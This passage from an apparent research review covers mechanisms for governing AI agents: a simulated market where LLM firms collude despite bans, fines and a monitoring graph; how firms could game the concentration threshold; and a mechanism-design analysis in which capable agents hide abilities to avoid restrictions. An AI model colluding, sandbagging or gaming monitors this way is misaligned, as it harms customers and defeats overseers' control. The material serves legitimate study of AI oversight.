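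The written ban made almost no difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 versus 2.93). The graph lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The threat alone wasn't enough, because 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Altogether, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The grades probably overstate the improvement. The monitor penalised specialisation and concentration, which the grades also measure, so firms could improve their grades just by learning to avoid what it penalised. Total profit, a more direct sign of what customers were paying, fell by only about 16%, and the fines themselves may account for part of that drop. Under the graph, firms also received regular feedback and instructions to diversify, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the fines.

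The paper acknowledges that firms could also game the thresholds. One condition for relief from a fine was that concentration, the sum of the squares of the two firms' market shares, be no more than 0.65. Shares of 77% and 23% meet it, since 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65. With the costs and demand in the earlier study, competing firms would split sales of each product about 64% to 36%. So two firms could meet this condition while keeping much of their division of the market.

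The fines worked on firms that were instructed to maximise long-run profit and could not leave and return under new names. An agent with another goal might ignore a fine, in which case the fine would have to be charged to an owner who minds paying it.

### When abilities and aims are unknown

To choose a penalty that an agent minds, a designer needs some idea of what the agent wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what a designer can achieve without knowing an agent's aims or abilities. The paper's main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a program that can break into a server can fail on purpose, but a program without that ability can't produce a successful break-in.

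The designer can provably limit the search to simple schemes in which the agent reports its abilities and aims, receives recommended actions, and does best by being honest and obedient. These schemes can achieve any outcome that is possible with one round of communication and a set of rewards. The rewards must deter the agent from lying, from disobeying, and from lying and then disobeying.

They also work out which outcomes rewards can achieve. Suppose a strong agent would gain 5 from the treatment meant for a weak one, and a weak agent would lose 3 from the treatment meant for a strong one. Keeping the strong agent honest requires paying at least 5 extra to agents that report being strong, but a weak agent would gain by claiming to be strong if the extra payment were more than 3. No payment can therefore prevent both lies. If the weak agent can't fake strength, a payment of 5 works. The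 full result applies the same kind of test to longer chains of agents that might imitate one another, and to what agents learn after reporting.

How useful this is depends on whether more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's. In a simplified model, if they do, the designer can do as well as someone who knew everything about the agents, because those that demonstrate ability get more freedom and use it well. If more capable agents have worse aims, asking agents about their ability achieves nothing, because the capable ones would pretend to be weak to avoid tighter restrictions. The designer's best remaining option is to give every agent the same permissions.

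These results assume that an agent has consistent preferences and responds to rewards. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences, although Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make future systems more consistent.

### Trials outside simulation

Of these proposals, only Törnberg's is in operation as an institution for agents. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous research agents. It applies five of the seven principles, including the exchange of reviews for submissions, and publishes machine-readable rules and a log of decisions. Törnberg has an interest in its success and reports no results yet, so it shows only that someone can build such a journal.

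Parts of the other proposals already exist for people. Some services verify that an account belongs to a unique person, and some communities issue their own currencies. According to Tomašev and colleagues, early studies found that these currencies could increase community participation but faced obstacles to adoption. Because these studies looked at people, they are weak evidence about how AI agents would behave.

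The governance graph has so far worked only in a simulated market. *House Rules* introduces another simulation, with a code marketplace and a poker tournament, for studying how scoring, reviews and visible identities change agents' behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small, supervised pilots, such as agents managing a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles. Such a pilot could also test fines, because it would have only a few known operators, who could not easily escape a penalty by changing names.
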